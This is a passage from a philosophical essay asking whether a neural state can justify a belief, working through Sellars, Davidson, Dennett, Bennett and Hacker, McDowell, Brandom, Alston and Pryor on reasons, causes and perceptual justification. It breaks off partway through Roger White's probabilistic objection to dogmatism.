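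They also argue that nobody asked where a woman decided to get married would name a part of her brain. This is true, but people asked where they caught a cold say "on the bus" and not "in my nose". Such answers show what people usually want to know when they ask "where", but don't settle where the infection or the decision is located.

### Sort of believing

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of their main targets, agrees in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007) that it would be a mistake to ascribe fully fledged beliefs to part of a brain. But he thinks that some parts do things so much like guessing and deciding that we are justified in stretching the words to cover them. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she really understands what doctors are. He suggests that a brain region can believe, in the same partial way, that a door in front of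 the person is open. Dennett calls treating something as if it had beliefs and goals the "intentional stance", and credits it with helping scientists form and test hypotheses.

Bennett and Hacker reply that the child passes some of the ordinary tests for having the belief. She says that Daddy is a doctor and points to his office when asked where the doctor is. No part of a brain passes any of these tests. They add that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much as brain processes resemble believing, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

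The joke misses Dennett's point, which is about what the parts do. A circuit that distinguishes open doors from walls, and passes the result to the circuits that steer the legs, performs some of the functions of a belief about a door. An ocean does nothing like this. *The brain perceives/infers*, a 2023 chapter, develops this idea by treating "inferring" as a functional term, which applies to a thing because of what it does. Most functions can be performed by several kinds of thing, so a brain might infer in an unusual way.

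Bennett and Hacker also ask a harder question, which is whether "sort of" believing something gives part of a brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. If the circuit responds to a painted door as it would to a real one, an engineer can reasonably say that it got something wrong. But the circuit can't defend its response when asked to, or withdraw it when told that the door is painted. Dennett may have shown that brain parts have something like content, but that doesn't place them in Sellars's space of reasons.

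Even this modest content comes from describing the circuit by its function, since a list of firing rates would not be enough. Dennett's reply therefore challenges the one-description premise, not the no-derivation premise, by giving a neural state a second description that may be relevant to what the state can support.

### Personal and subpersonal explanations

Dennett had allowed for this second kind of description in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he distinguished personal explanations, which are about people and what they do and feel, from "sub-personal" ones, which are about brains and nervous systems. According to Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Dennett wanted both kinds to count as psychological. Psychologists in the 1960s were explaining abilities such as seeing depth by dividing them into smaller abilities and assigning each to a subsystem. Critics accused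 them of the "homunculus fallacy", which is to explain how a person sees by imagining a little person inside whose sight also needs explaining. Dennett answered that there is no endless regress if each subsystem is simpler than the one it helps to explain, because the division eventually reaches parts too simple for anyone to ascribe mental states to them.

Later philosophers influenced by Sellars, sometimes called the Pittsburgh school, borrowed the distinction and matched personal explanation with the space of reasons and subpersonal explanation with the space of causes. (Drayson credits Sellars with both phrases, although the contrast with causes came from his readers.) This changed the distinction because, as Drayson points out, they use "subpersonal" for non-psychological explanations, such as physiological ones.

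We can say that Jones called the tie green because he saw it in good daylight, that a subsystem of his visual cortex estimated its colour by comparing light from the tie with light from its surroundings, and that certain cells fired at a certain rate. The statement about the subsystem is not pure physiology, because an estimate can be wrong. But the estimate isn't one of Jones's reasons either, because he has never heard of the subsystem and couldn't cite its estimate to the shopkeeper. If everything has to go into either a space of reasons or a space of causes, the estimate has no obvious place.

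Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends Dennett's early distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation, which she thinks he later weakened by giving up the independence of personal explanation. In her view, we can see mental states causing things only when we are talking about people. But a distinction between explanations doesn't show whether they concern different things. Dänzer, in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, applies the distinction primarily to statements, and two very different statements can be about the same event. The distinction therefore cannot establish the one-description premise without a further argument that the events are different too.

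### Levy on meanings and things

Pardo and Patterson, who follow Bennett and Hacker, offer such an argument about knowledge. It is nonsense to say "I know that it is raining, and it isn't raining", but it makes sense to say "My brain is in state S, and it isn't raining". So "I know that it is raining" and "My brain is in state S" differ in meaning, whatever state S is, and Pardo and Patterson conclude that knowledge cannot be a brain state.

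Levy replies that we cannot discover what things are by asking what it sounds right to say. In an example he takes from the logician Gottlob Frege, an early astronomer would have accepted that the evening star is the evening star but rejected as absurd the idea that it is the morning star. Yet both are the planet Venus. Similarly, people first picked out water as the stuff in rivers and lakes, and scientists later found that it was H₂O. Levy thinks we may pick out memory by ordinary behaviour in the same way, and leave scientists to find out what it is.

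The reply works against the argument from meaning, but it doesn't show that any mental state is a brain state, just as the astronomer could not have learned from Frege's example which lights in the sky were Venus. Knowledge is a poor candidate for a brain state, as Levy acknowledges in a note, because it is a relation between a person and the world. If someone had secretly replaced the tie with a blue one and lit it to look green, Jones's brain might have been in exactly the same state, but he wouldn't have known that the tie was green. Belief is a better candidate, since he could have believed that the tie was green in both cases.

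Levy also argues that some states of the visual system have truth conditions and so can misrepresent what is in front of the eyes. He wouldn't call them beliefs, because what else the person knows has little effect on them. If he is right, at least some neural states have content, and the content premise doesn't rule them out as justifiers.

However, having content is not enough to justify a belief, since a horoscope also has content. Drayson describes the philosopher Stephen Stich's work on states of this kind, which Stich called "subdoxastic" (below the level of belief). People have no conscious access to these states and cannot use the information they carry in reasoning or speech. If Jones cannot reason from such a state, it is hard to see how it could be among his reasons, even if it represents the colour of the tie correctly. Levy has removed one obstacle to saying that a neural state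 justifies a belief, but the states in his best examples are not the ones a person would cite as reasons.

### Can neuroscience justify logic?

A separate argument concerns the findings of neuroscience, rather than neural states. It comes from the comments on *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post praises philosophers who understand that "intuitions come from cognitive algorithms". One commenter added that logic and probability are also products of the brain, and inferred that the theory of knowledge depends on neuroscience. Another replied that if this means only that brains cause people to reason as they do, it has no bearing on whether they reason well. If it means that neuroscience justifies logic, it faces two difficulties.

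Euclid proved theorems about triangles some 2,300 years ago, when nobody knew what a neuron was. If his reasoning had needed support from neuroscience, he would not have been justified in believing any of those theorems.

The more serious difficulty is circularity. The physiologist believes that N hardly ever occurs in Jones unless something green is in view. To establish this, she has to record many trials and calculate how likely her results would be by chance. If a colleague doubts the statistical method, she cannot answer by citing her finding about N, or any other finding she reached by the same method. In general, neuroscientists are justified in accepting their findings only if they can already rely on logic and statistics, so those findings cannot justify logic and statistics.

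Psychologists can find out how badly people reason. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They need to turn over the A and the 7, but most people leave out the 7. But Wason could mark their answers only because he already knew which cards the rule required them to turn over.

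An obvious reply is that all justification is circular in this way. Anyone asked to justify logic has to use logic to do it. The post says that justification "rests in the lens that can see its flaws", which suggests a mind that uses its own faculties to examine and correct them. If logicians may rely on logic when they defend it, neuroscientists could fairly ask why they may not do the same.

Flanagan and Martin (2012) give a good example of such correction in a note to *Science and the Modest Image of Epistemology*. A simple rule of induction is to expect future cases to follow the proportion found so far. If seven of the ten swans we have seen were white, we give the next swan a seven in ten chance of being white. People learned to add that the sample must be large and representative, which eventually led to modern statistics. They used inductive reasoning to improve inductive reasoning,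 much as Sellars would expect in a self-correcting enterprise.

The reply shows that circularity does not always defeat a justification, but some circular support is worthless. A gambler who always expects his luck to change may notice that this method has failed every time so far and conclude, by the same method, that it is about to start working. The history of induction is more impressive because the evidence could, and did, count against the simple rule.

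Moreover, there would be no neuroscience without logic, whereas Euclid's proofs would be just as good if neuroscience didn't exist. The circularity argument therefore still works against the claim that logic ultimately rests on brain research, but not against the more modest claim that studying the brain might lead us to change some of the ways we reason.

The essay *How Is Neuroscience Possible?* goes much further. It argues that scientific inquiry is pointless unless evidence can change what researchers believe. On its account, if the mind is just the brain, operating by physical laws, then evidence as such has no influence on belief, and we would have no reason to believe the findings of neuroscience. The first premise is hard to dispute, but the essay also has to assume that a belief produced by brain processes cannot be a response to evidence, which is roughly the point in dispute. Flanagan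 and Martin agree that scientists would undermine their own authority if they denied that people can make up their minds by epistemic standards. They conclude that science should explain this ability, and they think it can.

### Nonsense or just false?

Someone who cites brain research in defence of statistics supports claims with other claims, which is the right kind of support, so they make no category mistake. The circularity argument objects to the order of support, because the brain research itself relies on statistics.

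Bennett and Hacker allege a category mistake, and Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, connects their view with Ryle's. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, explain that the "fallacy" is strictly an "illicit predication", which means applying a word to something of the wrong kind, rather than a bad argument. But the sentence they reject is "The brain believes that the tie is green". A physiologist can say that N justifies Jones's belief without supposing that N, or the brain, believes anything.

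It is also doubtful that even the claims they criticize are nonsense. They appeal to the rules for using psychological words correctly, but neuroscientists who say that brains infer things seem to understand one another well enough. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on their criticism, argues that the criticism fails by its own standards and notes that the neuroscientists who know of it don't endorse it.

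The three-premise argument is supposed to show that "N justifies Jones's belief" is false, which doesn't require calling the sentence nonsense. Nobody would construct an argument to refute a nonsensical sentence such as "Tuesday is heavier than the library." But someone who rejects one of the three premises can still claim that N justifies Jones's belief.

Rorty's charge against Locke comes closer to Ryle's story of the visitor looking for the university. Suppose the shopkeeper asks what grounds Jones has for his belief, and the physiologist answers with more and more detail about N, expecting that a complete enough record will contain his grounds. She is making the visitor's mistake. But she might mean that N *is* Jones's seeing that the tie is green, described in the vocabulary of physiology. In that case she has made no category mistake, and a critic would have to argue that seeing cannot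 be a brain process to show that she is wrong.

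## Can a thought be a brain process and still be justified?

According to the one-description premise, what a neural state can justify depends only on its physiological description. The premise is false if some neural states are also thoughts, because a thought has content and can support other thoughts. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars (1962) saw "no barrier in principle" to identifying conceptual thinking with processes in the nervous system. He therefore had good reason to reject the premise, even though his phrase "space of reasons" inspired the objection that relies on it.

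### Two images of a man in a shop

Sellars's essay compares two pictures of human beings, which he calls the manifest image and the scientific image. The manifest image is the framework in which people first came to think of themselves as people. It contains persons, who act for reasons, and objects such as a tie that is green all over. People keep refining it by careful observation and even by statistics, so it isn't primitive. A tailor who discovers that one kind of cloth fades faster than another is still working within it. The only method Sellars excludes is explaining what we perceive by positing things that we can't perceive. Scientists have used that method to gradually build up the scientific image, in which persons and ties are both complex systems of particles.

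Each image is meant to be complete, so the two seem to conflict. The tie might be a system of particles, as a forest is a number of trees. Or the tie might be what really exists, and talk of particles a useful tool for dealing with the world. Sellars prefers a third view, on which the tie as we ordinarily conceive it is the way a system of particles appears to human minds.

Descartes was prepared to say that a chair is a system of imperceptible particles, but not that thinking is a brain process. As Sellars reconstructs his reasoning, people had a clear idea of thinking before anyone suspected that the brain was involved, so thinking cannot be a brain process. But people also knew what chairs were long before they had heard of imperceptible particles, so the same argument would show that a chair cannot be a system of such particles.

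A better reason to hesitate concerns qualities. If we say that the tie is really a system of colourless particles, we have to put its green somewhere else, usually in the mind of the person looking at it. If thoughts also have qualities that we notice when we attend to them, then saying that thoughts are brain processes means finding a place for those qualities too. We can't put them in our awareness of our thoughts, because that awareness is itself a thought, so the same problem would arise again.

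Sellars answers that we know our thoughts by the sentences that would express them, not by qualities such as colour or texture. When Jones notices that he is thinking that it is cold outside, he knows that something is going on in him that the sentence "It is cold outside" would properly express. Novelists seem to understand this, since they report a character's thoughts by quoting them, as they would quote a remark.

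### Castling by telegraph

Suppose some people are following a chess game in another country by telegraph, and they read that White has castled (moved the king two squares towards a rook and put the rook on the king's other side). They don't know what the pieces look like, and the pieces might be carved ivory or bottle tops. The pieces must have some shape and size, but the concept of castling doesn't specify which, because a piece is the king if it plays the king's part in the game.

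Sellars uses this example to suggest that our concept of a thought may be equally abstract. Jones's thought that the tie is green would be whatever in him plays a role like that of the sentence "The tie is green" in speech. It tends to occur when he looks at a green tie. It supports the thought that the tie is coloured and excludes the thought that it is red all over, and if he wants something to match a green hat, it may lead him to buy the tie. None of this specifies what the thought consists of, so it could consist of neurons firing.

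Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, applies the same idea to words. Someone who tells an English speaker that the German word "rot" means red is classifying "rot" by its function, with "red" as an example of a word that has that function. The function has three parts. Speakers respond to what they perceive by saying things, they move from saying one thing to saying another, and they go from saying "I will now raise my hand" to raising it. Avoiding certain combinations of statements matters most. We wouldn't describe Tom as saying "It is not raining", rather than just making the noises, if he were also disposed to say seriously "It is raining and it is not raining".

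Sellars distinguishes the job a word does from the sounds or marks that do it. He notes that philosophers who described thought as inner speech had not drawn this distinction clearly, so they said little about what their inner words were made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first to state explicitly what philosophers now call functionalism about thoughts, the view that a state is a thought because of what it does.

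### The Ryleans

Sellars's 1956 essay contains a story about how people might have arrived at the concept of a thought. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* presents this story as a reply to the Cartesian view that we can get the concept only by having thoughts and attending to them.

The story concerns a prehistoric people, the Ryleans, whom Sellars named after Gilbert Ryle. They can talk about public objects, reason about what would happen if things were different, and say what their words mean, but they have no concept of anything going on inside a person. They understand intelligent behaviour when the person thinks out loud while acting, but they are puzzled when, for example, a woman says nothing for ten minutes and then lays out the right tools for mending a cart.

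One of them, whom Sellars also calls Jones (not the man in the shop), develops a theory to explain this. He proposes that people have thoughts, which are inner episodes rather like speech, even when they are silent, and that speaking aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with these thoughts. Jones says how thoughts resemble speech and what they cause, but he has no view about what they are made of.

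In the 1962 essay, Sellars compares this to the discovery of germs. Someone might first think of the cause of a disease as something like a colony of invisible rabbits, which multiplies quickly, spreads between people and makes them ill. Later, other people find, through microscopes, bacilli that do all this. They have discovered that germs are bacilli, and the original idea does not rule this out. Neurophysiologists might similarly discover what the Rylean theorist's inner episodes are.

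Ausonio Marras thought Sellars's story incoherent, and Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett thought it too implausible to take seriously. Sellars needs it only to be coherent, since he is trying to show that the Cartesian view isn't the only possible one. Even if the people in the story could never have lived, our concept of a thought might still leave open what thoughts are made of.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm also objected more specifically that whenever we say what a word means, we implicitly refer to thoughts. If so, the Ryleans already have the concept their theorist is supposed to invent. Sellars replied that thoughts come first in the order of being, because people's remarks normally result from their thinking, but that language comes first in the order of knowing. The Ryleans had thoughts before they had any idea that they did, much as people had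 infections before anyone had heard of germs. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, provided that we can explain a word's function without mentioning thoughts.

### The pink ice cube

The Rylean theorist also posits sensations, to explain why people sometimes think they see things that aren't there. Sellars did not think sensations could be treated in the same way as thoughts. We conceive of a thought by analogy with what a sentence *does*, but of a sensation of blue by analogy with what a blue surface *is like*. So to be a sensation of blue, a brain process must resemble the surface in quality as well as play the right role.

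Sellars explains the difficulty with a pink ice cube. A system can have properties that its parts lack. Pieces of wood can make up a ladder although none of them is a ladder, because being a ladder is just a matter of how the pieces are shaped and arranged. Pink doesn't seem to be like that. The cube looks pink through and through, so that every region of it, however small, is pink too. Sellars calls this "ultimate homogeneity" and thinks sensations of colour share it. A group of neurons lacks it, because if we keep dividing the group we reach single neurons, and the state of a single neuron is not the state of a group.

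Sellars concludes that sensations cannot be states of the brain if the brain is ultimately a system of particles. He says that we would then also have to stop identifying thoughts with brain processes, because thinking and sensing are so closely connected in perception. He hoped that physicists would eventually replace particles with something more continuous that could include the qualities of sensation.

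The argument depends on the principle that every property of a system consists in the properties and relations of its parts. Sellars says he accepts this principle without argument. His retreat on whether thoughts are brain processes also seems too hasty. Even if Jones's sensation of green turned out not to be physical, it could still prompt a thought that consists of neurons firing, just as a chess player can use ivory pieces even if he receives his opponent's moves by smoke signal.

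N, however, occurs in Jones's visual cortex, where Sellars locates the neural analogues of sensations. On Sellars's view, then, N probably corresponds to Jones's sensation of green rather than to a thought, so it does not justify his belief about the colour. A better candidate for a brain process that justifies a belief would come later in the chain of events from Jones's eyes to his mouth. Suppose the physiologist also records a process, T, that *is* Jones's thought that the tie is green, and Jones infers from this thought that the tie will go with his jacket. If the inference is good, T justifies his belief about the jacket. If that belief is also a brain process, then one brain process justifies another.

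### His ninth thought since breakfast

T doesn't support any conclusion about jackets when described as a firing of cells, but it doesn't follow that T supports no such conclusion.

Suppose a tenor sets off an avalanche by singing a top C, and the note is the first thing the local newspaper reports the next morning. The sentence "What the newspaper reported first caused the avalanche" is then true, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the snow fell. In *Mental Events* (1970), the American philosopher Donald Davidson writes that causality and identity relate individual events "no matter how described", whereas we can explain an event only under a particular description.

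Justifying resembles explaining in this respect. Suppose that Jones's thought that the tie is green was also his ninth thought since breakfast. We could say that his ninth thought since breakfast justifies his belief about the jacket. This picks out the right thought, but the thought doesn't support anything by being the ninth. Some philosophers would call the sentence true but unhelpful. Others would call it false, because the thought justifies the belief only *as* a thought that the tie is green. On either view, the thought can still support the belief after someone has counted it or a physiologist has measured its firing rate.

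A banknote's chemistry doesn't make it money. If an employee at the printing works secretly printed extra twenty-pound notes with the same materials and plates, they would be chemically identical to genuine notes but still counterfeit. Yet a genuine note is a piece of paper, and a baker who accepts one for bread receives a single object that is both paper and money.

The example also shows how modest the identification can be. Coins are money too, and they have a different chemistry. Similarly, Jones's thought that the tie is green might be one pattern of firing, and the shopkeeper's thought that it is green might be another. Philosophers call this *token* identity, because it identifies particular events, as opposed to *type* identity, which identifies kinds of event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, most earlier identity theorists thought that we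 could establish token identities only by first discovering laws that connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. Davidson thought that there were no strict laws of this sort, and he argued *from* their absence to token identity. (In lecture notes on naturalism, Brandom finds much the same picture in Sellars, more than a decade earlier.)

Davidson's argument has three premises. The first is that some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them, as when someone sees a ship approaching and comes to believe that it is approaching. The second is that events related as cause and effect fall under a strict law. The third is that there are no strict laws by which we can predict and explain mental events. So when Jones's noticing the tie causes his hand to move, some strict law must cover the two events, but it can't apply to the noticing under its mental description.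 The noticing must therefore also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event.

If Davidson's argument works, at least some mental events really are physical, whereas Sellars had argued only that nothing prevents thoughts from being physical. But Davidson treats the premise about strict laws as an assumption, and many of his critics reject it. He also says that his theory doesn't cover states, if these differ from events. It therefore applies more clearly to Jones's noticing that the tie is green than to the belief that he still holds a week later. Resisting the objection doesn't require Davidson's conclusion, however. The objection is supposed to show that *no* neural state can justify a belief, so anyone who makes it has to rule out the possibility that some neural states are thoughts.

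### What gives a brain process its role?

Anyone who identifies thoughts with brain processes still has to explain what gives a brain process its role, because fitting the right pattern isn't enough. Two leaves blowing across a chequered courtyard may happen to move as a king and a rook do in castling, but that doesn't make their movement a chess move.

Part of the answer is that Jones's brain controls what he does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when Sellars credits someone with a thought, he places it in the space of reasons, but he also implies that the person has a "behavioral control system" in which something like inference goes on. The system's states have to lead to one another roughly as the corresponding claims support one another, and they have to be connected to the senses and to action. These requirements exclude the leaves, but they tell us only how the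 states tend to follow one another, and people can have settled tendencies to reason badly. A gambler may always move from "It has come up heads four times" to "It will be tails next". To call his inference bad, we need a standard of good reasoning in addition to a description of how he tends to reason.

Sellars looks for the standard in the way people learn to speak. Parents think that a child ought to respond to red things by saying "This is red", and they encourage him when he does and correct him when he doesn't. At first the child conforms to the rule without grasping it. His response can be correct even though it isn't an action, just as it can be correct to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved. Later he learns to criticize what other people say, and then what he says himself. On this account, T has its role partly because the people who brought Jones up could already tell good inferences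 from bad ones and helped to shape how his brain works.

Gauker (2026) complains that Sellars does not clearly explain the moves that give expressions their meaning, or provide any basis for evaluating them. The second complaint is serious here because calling a belief justified is evaluating it. The story about parents explains how standards pass from one generation to the next, but not what makes them correct or how the first speakers came to have any standards.

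A banknote is money because people accept it as money, whereas nobody accepts or refuses a neural state. But something that nobody else sees can still have a role, as in the telegraphed chess game. A bottle top on one player's table is a rook because of its place in that game, even though his opponent never sees it and only holds him to the moves he reports. Other people similarly hold Jones to what he says, and T may have its role because of its place in his saying those things and acting on them. This seems to be the right sort of account, though it is only a sketch.

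Sellars also didn't think that a longer physiological description would supply what is missing. He held that thinking of someone as a person means thinking of him as bound up with oneself in "a network of rights and duties", and as sharing a community's general intentions about what its members are to do. He wanted to join this way of thinking to the scientific image rather than derive it from that image. Identifying thoughts with brain processes doesn't depend on whether the norms themselves reduce to natural facts.

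Brandom (2026) reads Sellars as holding that even to call something a believing is to do something other than describe it. This need not rule out identifying T with a belief, though it may seem to if "belief" doesn't describe anything. A referee who says "That move was illegal" is also doing more than describing how a piece of wood travelled, but he is still talking about that movement of that piece. Sellars's own wording about persons is milder than Brandom's. When we say that someone thought it his duty to do one thing but was forced to do another, Sellars writes, "One does, indeed, describe him, but one does something more."

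The objection therefore fails as an argument that no neural state can justify a belief. A critic could still defend that conclusion by showing that thoughts cannot be brain processes, but not merely by pointing out that physiologists don't mention reasons. The weaker claim that no neural state justifies a belief in virtue of its physiology still stands. Someone who knew every firing rate in T, but nothing about what Jones was thinking, could not say whether he was entitled to his conclusion about the jacket. The identification also doesn't show that N can justify Jones's belief about the colour of the tie. If N corresponds to a sensation, it can do so only if a sensation can justify a belief, which Sellars denied.

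## Can experience or reliable causation justify a belief without further beliefs?

According to the content premise, only something with propositional content can justify a belief. If neural state N corresponds to Jones's sensation of green, and sensations have no such content, then N cannot justify his belief that the tie is green. But many epistemologists reject the premise. Some think that simply having an experience can justify a belief. Others think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about the process.

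### Davidson's slogan

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson argued that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief." This is stricter than the content premise because beliefs aren't the only states with content. Jones can imagine that the shop has tinted lamps without believing it, and his imagining still has content.

Davidson argues that because a sensation isn't a belief or any other attitude to a proposition, it has no logical relation to a belief. It can only cause a belief, and a causal explanation of a belief doesn't show that the belief is justified. So Jones's sensation makes him believe that the tie is green, but only his other beliefs, such as his belief that the light is good, can support this one.

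This raises the worry that all of Jones's beliefs might fit together and still be false. Davidson replied that we can work out what someone believes only by taking his simplest beliefs to be about whatever usually causes them. If green things usually make Jones say "This is green", he is talking about green things, and most of these remarks are true. On this view, the causes of Jones's beliefs help determine what they are about, but they aren't his reasons for holding them.

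Howard-Snyder, in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*, points out that nobody thinks an experience justifies a belief merely by causing it. Those who think experiences can justify beliefs always add a condition. Some require that the person wouldn't have had the experience unless the belief were true, and others require that he has no good reason to distrust it. Davidson's remark about causal explanation doesn't count against any of these views.

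Davidson may have meant instead that whatever justifies a belief must confirm it, and that only something with propositional content can confirm anything. Howard-Snyder answers that this fails on either of the two usual ideas of justification. If being justified means violating no duty in believing something, a person who does his best can be justified even if, through bad luck, nothing confirms his belief. If it means believing in a way that is likely to lead to truth, then a state without propositional content can confirm a belief. When Howard-Snyder's wife pinches him and he believes that he feels pain, the pain itself makes it very likely that he is right.

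The pain example is persuasive, but the principle behind it would allow many other states to justify beliefs. N hardly ever occurs in Jones unless something green is in view, so N also makes his belief about the tie likely to be true. If that were enough, N would justify the belief even though Jones has never heard of N. Some philosophers accept this. Others will say that the pain is a better candidate because Howard-Snyder feels it, in which case a state's being conscious matters as well as its making the belief likely to be true.

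Davidson also gave a reason that would count directly against N. He said that mere events, whether outside us or in our sensory apparatus, produce perceptual beliefs, and that such events can't confirm anything. But as Howard-Snyder notes, a belief is also an event in the world, so by this reasoning no belief could confirm another. Restricting the claim to events in the sensory apparatus doesn't help much, because it doesn't explain why events at that stage of perception can't confirm a belief.

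### Excuses and justifications

In *Mind and World*, McDowell complains that bare sensory impacts can give us only excuses for our beliefs, not justifications. If a lorry shoves a stationary car through a red light, the car's driver has an excuse for crossing but no justification. An ambulance driver who crosses to reach a patient has a justification. Similarly, if the tie merely causes Jones to have a belief, we can't blame him for it, but we haven't yet found anything in the belief's favour.

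McDowell therefore agrees with Davidson that a bare impact can't be a reason. But as *Disenchanting the World* (Koons, 2004) explains, McDowell thinks philosophers swing between two unsatisfactory positions. One treats bare sensations as reasons, which is the Myth of the Given. The other says that beliefs answer only to other beliefs, which leaves our thinking unconstrained by the world.

McDowell argues that experience already has conceptual content. When Jones looks at the tie, his seeing it involves the concepts he acquired in learning to talk. His experience presents it as a fact that the tie is green, and he can accept this or, if he suspects the lighting, refuse to. The experience isn't a belief, so Davidson's slogan is false. But it has content, so McDowell can keep the content premise and still say that Jones's experience is his reason.

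Koons asks where this content comes from. If a sensation gets its content from the surrounding concepts and beliefs, then the same sensation could have different contents for different people. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagined people who feel high and low "caloric pressure" where we feel hot and cold. Their sensations might be just like ours, and no one could tell from the sensations which set of concepts was better. The world would then constrain our thinking less than McDowell wanted. But if a sensation has its content regardless of what else the person knows, the view is very close to the one Sellars attacked.

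Koons's worry about rival sets of concepts seems overstated. Chemists once described burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They gave up the concept partly because metals got heavier when burnt, though they were supposed to lose phlogiston. The chemists could describe what they saw on their scales without first settling the theory of burning. A long series of experiences gave them reason to change their concepts, even though no single experience determined which concepts to use.

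According to Thaning's *McDowell's New Conceptualism*, McDowell later gave up the views that experience has propositional content and that everything we know just by looking must be part of what the experience presents. A birdwatcher may know at once that a bird is a cardinal, although her experience presents only a bird of a certain shape and colour. McDowell still thinks that experience is conceptual, because she could put what it presents into words. If he is right, the content premise is too strict as it stands, because something can be a reason for a belief without itself presenting a claim.

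### Brandom does without experience

Brandom doesn't think that experience has to supply Jones with reasons. In *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, he explains observation as a combination of two abilities. The first is responding reliably to different things in different ways, as a piece of iron does by rusting in some surroundings and not in others. The second is making a claim and knowing what follows from it and what would count against it. Jones has both abilities, so unlike the iron, he responds to the green tie with a claim whose implications he understands.

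Brandom's account of Jones mentions the tie and the claim, but nothing that Jones feels in between. Presumably N is part of the mechanism that makes him reliable. He needn't be aware of N or of any corresponding sensation, and neither is his reason.

deVries (2011), in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, considers this neglect of sensation a serious shortcoming and a departure from Sellars. Yet he also mentions a condition that gives Brandom some support. People with blindsight, usually caused by damage to the visual cortex, can correctly report some features of things they have no experience of seeing. So experience isn't always needed for a correct response. However, these patients typically say they are guessing, and they have to be encouraged to answer at all. Jones doesn't feel that he is guessing about the tie, and it is natural to think that this is because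 he can see it.

deVries defends Sellars's own view, on which sensations are real but are not reasons. He compares a sensation to a window. A clean window helps us see the garden, and we don't have to examine the glass first and draw conclusions about the garden from it. We notice the glass only when it is dirty or cracked, and similarly we notice our sensations mainly when we suffer illusions or hallucinations.

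On his account, sensations still bear indirectly on justification. People have to find out by investigation which of their claims they can settle by observation and when to trust those observations. For example, we can see that an ice cube is pink, but we have to touch it to feel that it is cold. A theory of sensations helps to explain such limits. Similarly, the physiologist's research on N might show that colour reports are unreliable under a certain kind of lamp. Her findings would then be relevant to whether Jones should trust his eyes, although N itself would still not be his reason for thinking that the tie is green.

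### What a look can do

Alston thinks that Sellars and his successors have left out the most distinctive thing about perception. Suppose you are standing in front of your garden with your eyes shut, remembering the trees and wondering whether there are any squirrels. Then you open your eyes, and the trees and squirrels are simply there before you. You may already have had many correct thoughts about the garden, so the change can't just be that you have more thoughts about it.

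Alston's explanation is that things now *appear* to you in certain ways. Appearing doesn't require concepts, and it relates you to the trees themselves rather than to sense data. Sellars treats "looks green" as a claim without an endorsement. Alston objects that this describes what would be true if John the tie-seller endorsed the claim, but not what the look is like.

Alston holds that how a thing looks is a fallible but reliable guide to how it is, and that it can justify a belief without support from other beliefs. The tie's looking green to Jones therefore justifies him in believing that it is green. This contradicts the content premise, because a look has no propositional content.

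In *Phenomenal Character and the Myth of the Given*, Liang (2006) replies on Sellars's behalf that we can admit that looks have a felt character without treating that character as nonconceptual knowledge. This limited point seems right. The garden example shows that seeing differs from thinking, but a difference in felt character doesn't by itself explain how an experience supports a belief.

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, also holds that an experience can justify a belief by itself. If it perceptually seems to Jones that the tie is green, he thereby has some justification for believing that it is. He doesn't need to think about his experience, know that his eyes are reliable or be able to give an argument that would convince a sceptic. The justification is "prima facie", meaning that other evidence can defeat it. Jones may lose his justification if the shopkeeper tells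 him about tinted lamps, but he didn't need to rule out such lamps to have it.

Pryor calls this position "dogmatism". It doesn't cover everything people believe by looking. A driver who glances at her fuel gauge may immediately think that she is out of petrol, but her experience alone justifies only a simpler belief, perhaps about where the needle is. Her belief about the petrol also depends on what she knows about gauges. Pryor also doesn't think that Jones uses his experience as evidence, in the sense of reasoning from a premise about it. He compares Jones to someone who has a justified belief that it is cold *and* raining. She is also justified in believing that it is raining, without first having to notice that she holds the longer belief.

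In this paper, Pryor assumes that experiences have propositional content, so in rejecting Davidson's slogan he does not necessarily reject the content premise. His later examples threaten the premise more, and Raleigh uses them to attack it in *Against an Inferentialist Dogma*. A headache seems to justify me in believing that I have a headache, and a feeling of tiredness seems to justify me in believing that I am tired, but neither seems to do so by being a premise.

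Raleigh finds that philosophers have often asserted the content premise but seldom argued for it. Most just say that they can't understand how anything could support a belief except as a premise supports a conclusion. He suspects that some moved too easily from "reason" to "reasoning". Others may have noticed that we have to use a proposition to *state* a reason and concluded that the reason must itself be a proposition. But we have to use a proposition to state anything, including the fact that someone has a headache, and a headache is not a proposition.

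He also proposes an alternative to the model of premise and conclusion. If a person is conscious of the very thing that makes her belief true, that relation seems well suited to justify the belief. The relation has to be conscious because we are related in countless unconscious ways to things that would make our beliefs true. The proposal therefore does more to explain how Jones's headache could justify a belief than how N could. If N *is* his sensation of green, he is conscious of something when N occurs, but it doesn't follow that he is aware of it as a pattern of firing.

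The headache is also an especially easy case, because the belief is about the experience that is supposed to justify it. Jones's belief is about a tie, and he could have the same sensation with no tie in front of him. *Perceptual Justification* (2024) calls the step from an experience to a belief about the external world a "quasi-inference". As in an inference, the starting point can support a false conclusion, but here the starting point is an experience rather than a proposition. To defend immediate justification for beliefs about ties, we need to explain why this step is a good one.

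### The white tie under a green lamp

Roger White, in *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), uses probability to argue that Jones needs some justification before he looks. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the tie is green, and a 1 per cent chance that it is white but a hidden lamp is making it look green. For simplicity, suppose also that the tie will look green in both cases and no others. Before Jones looks, the chance that there is no such trick is 99 per cent.

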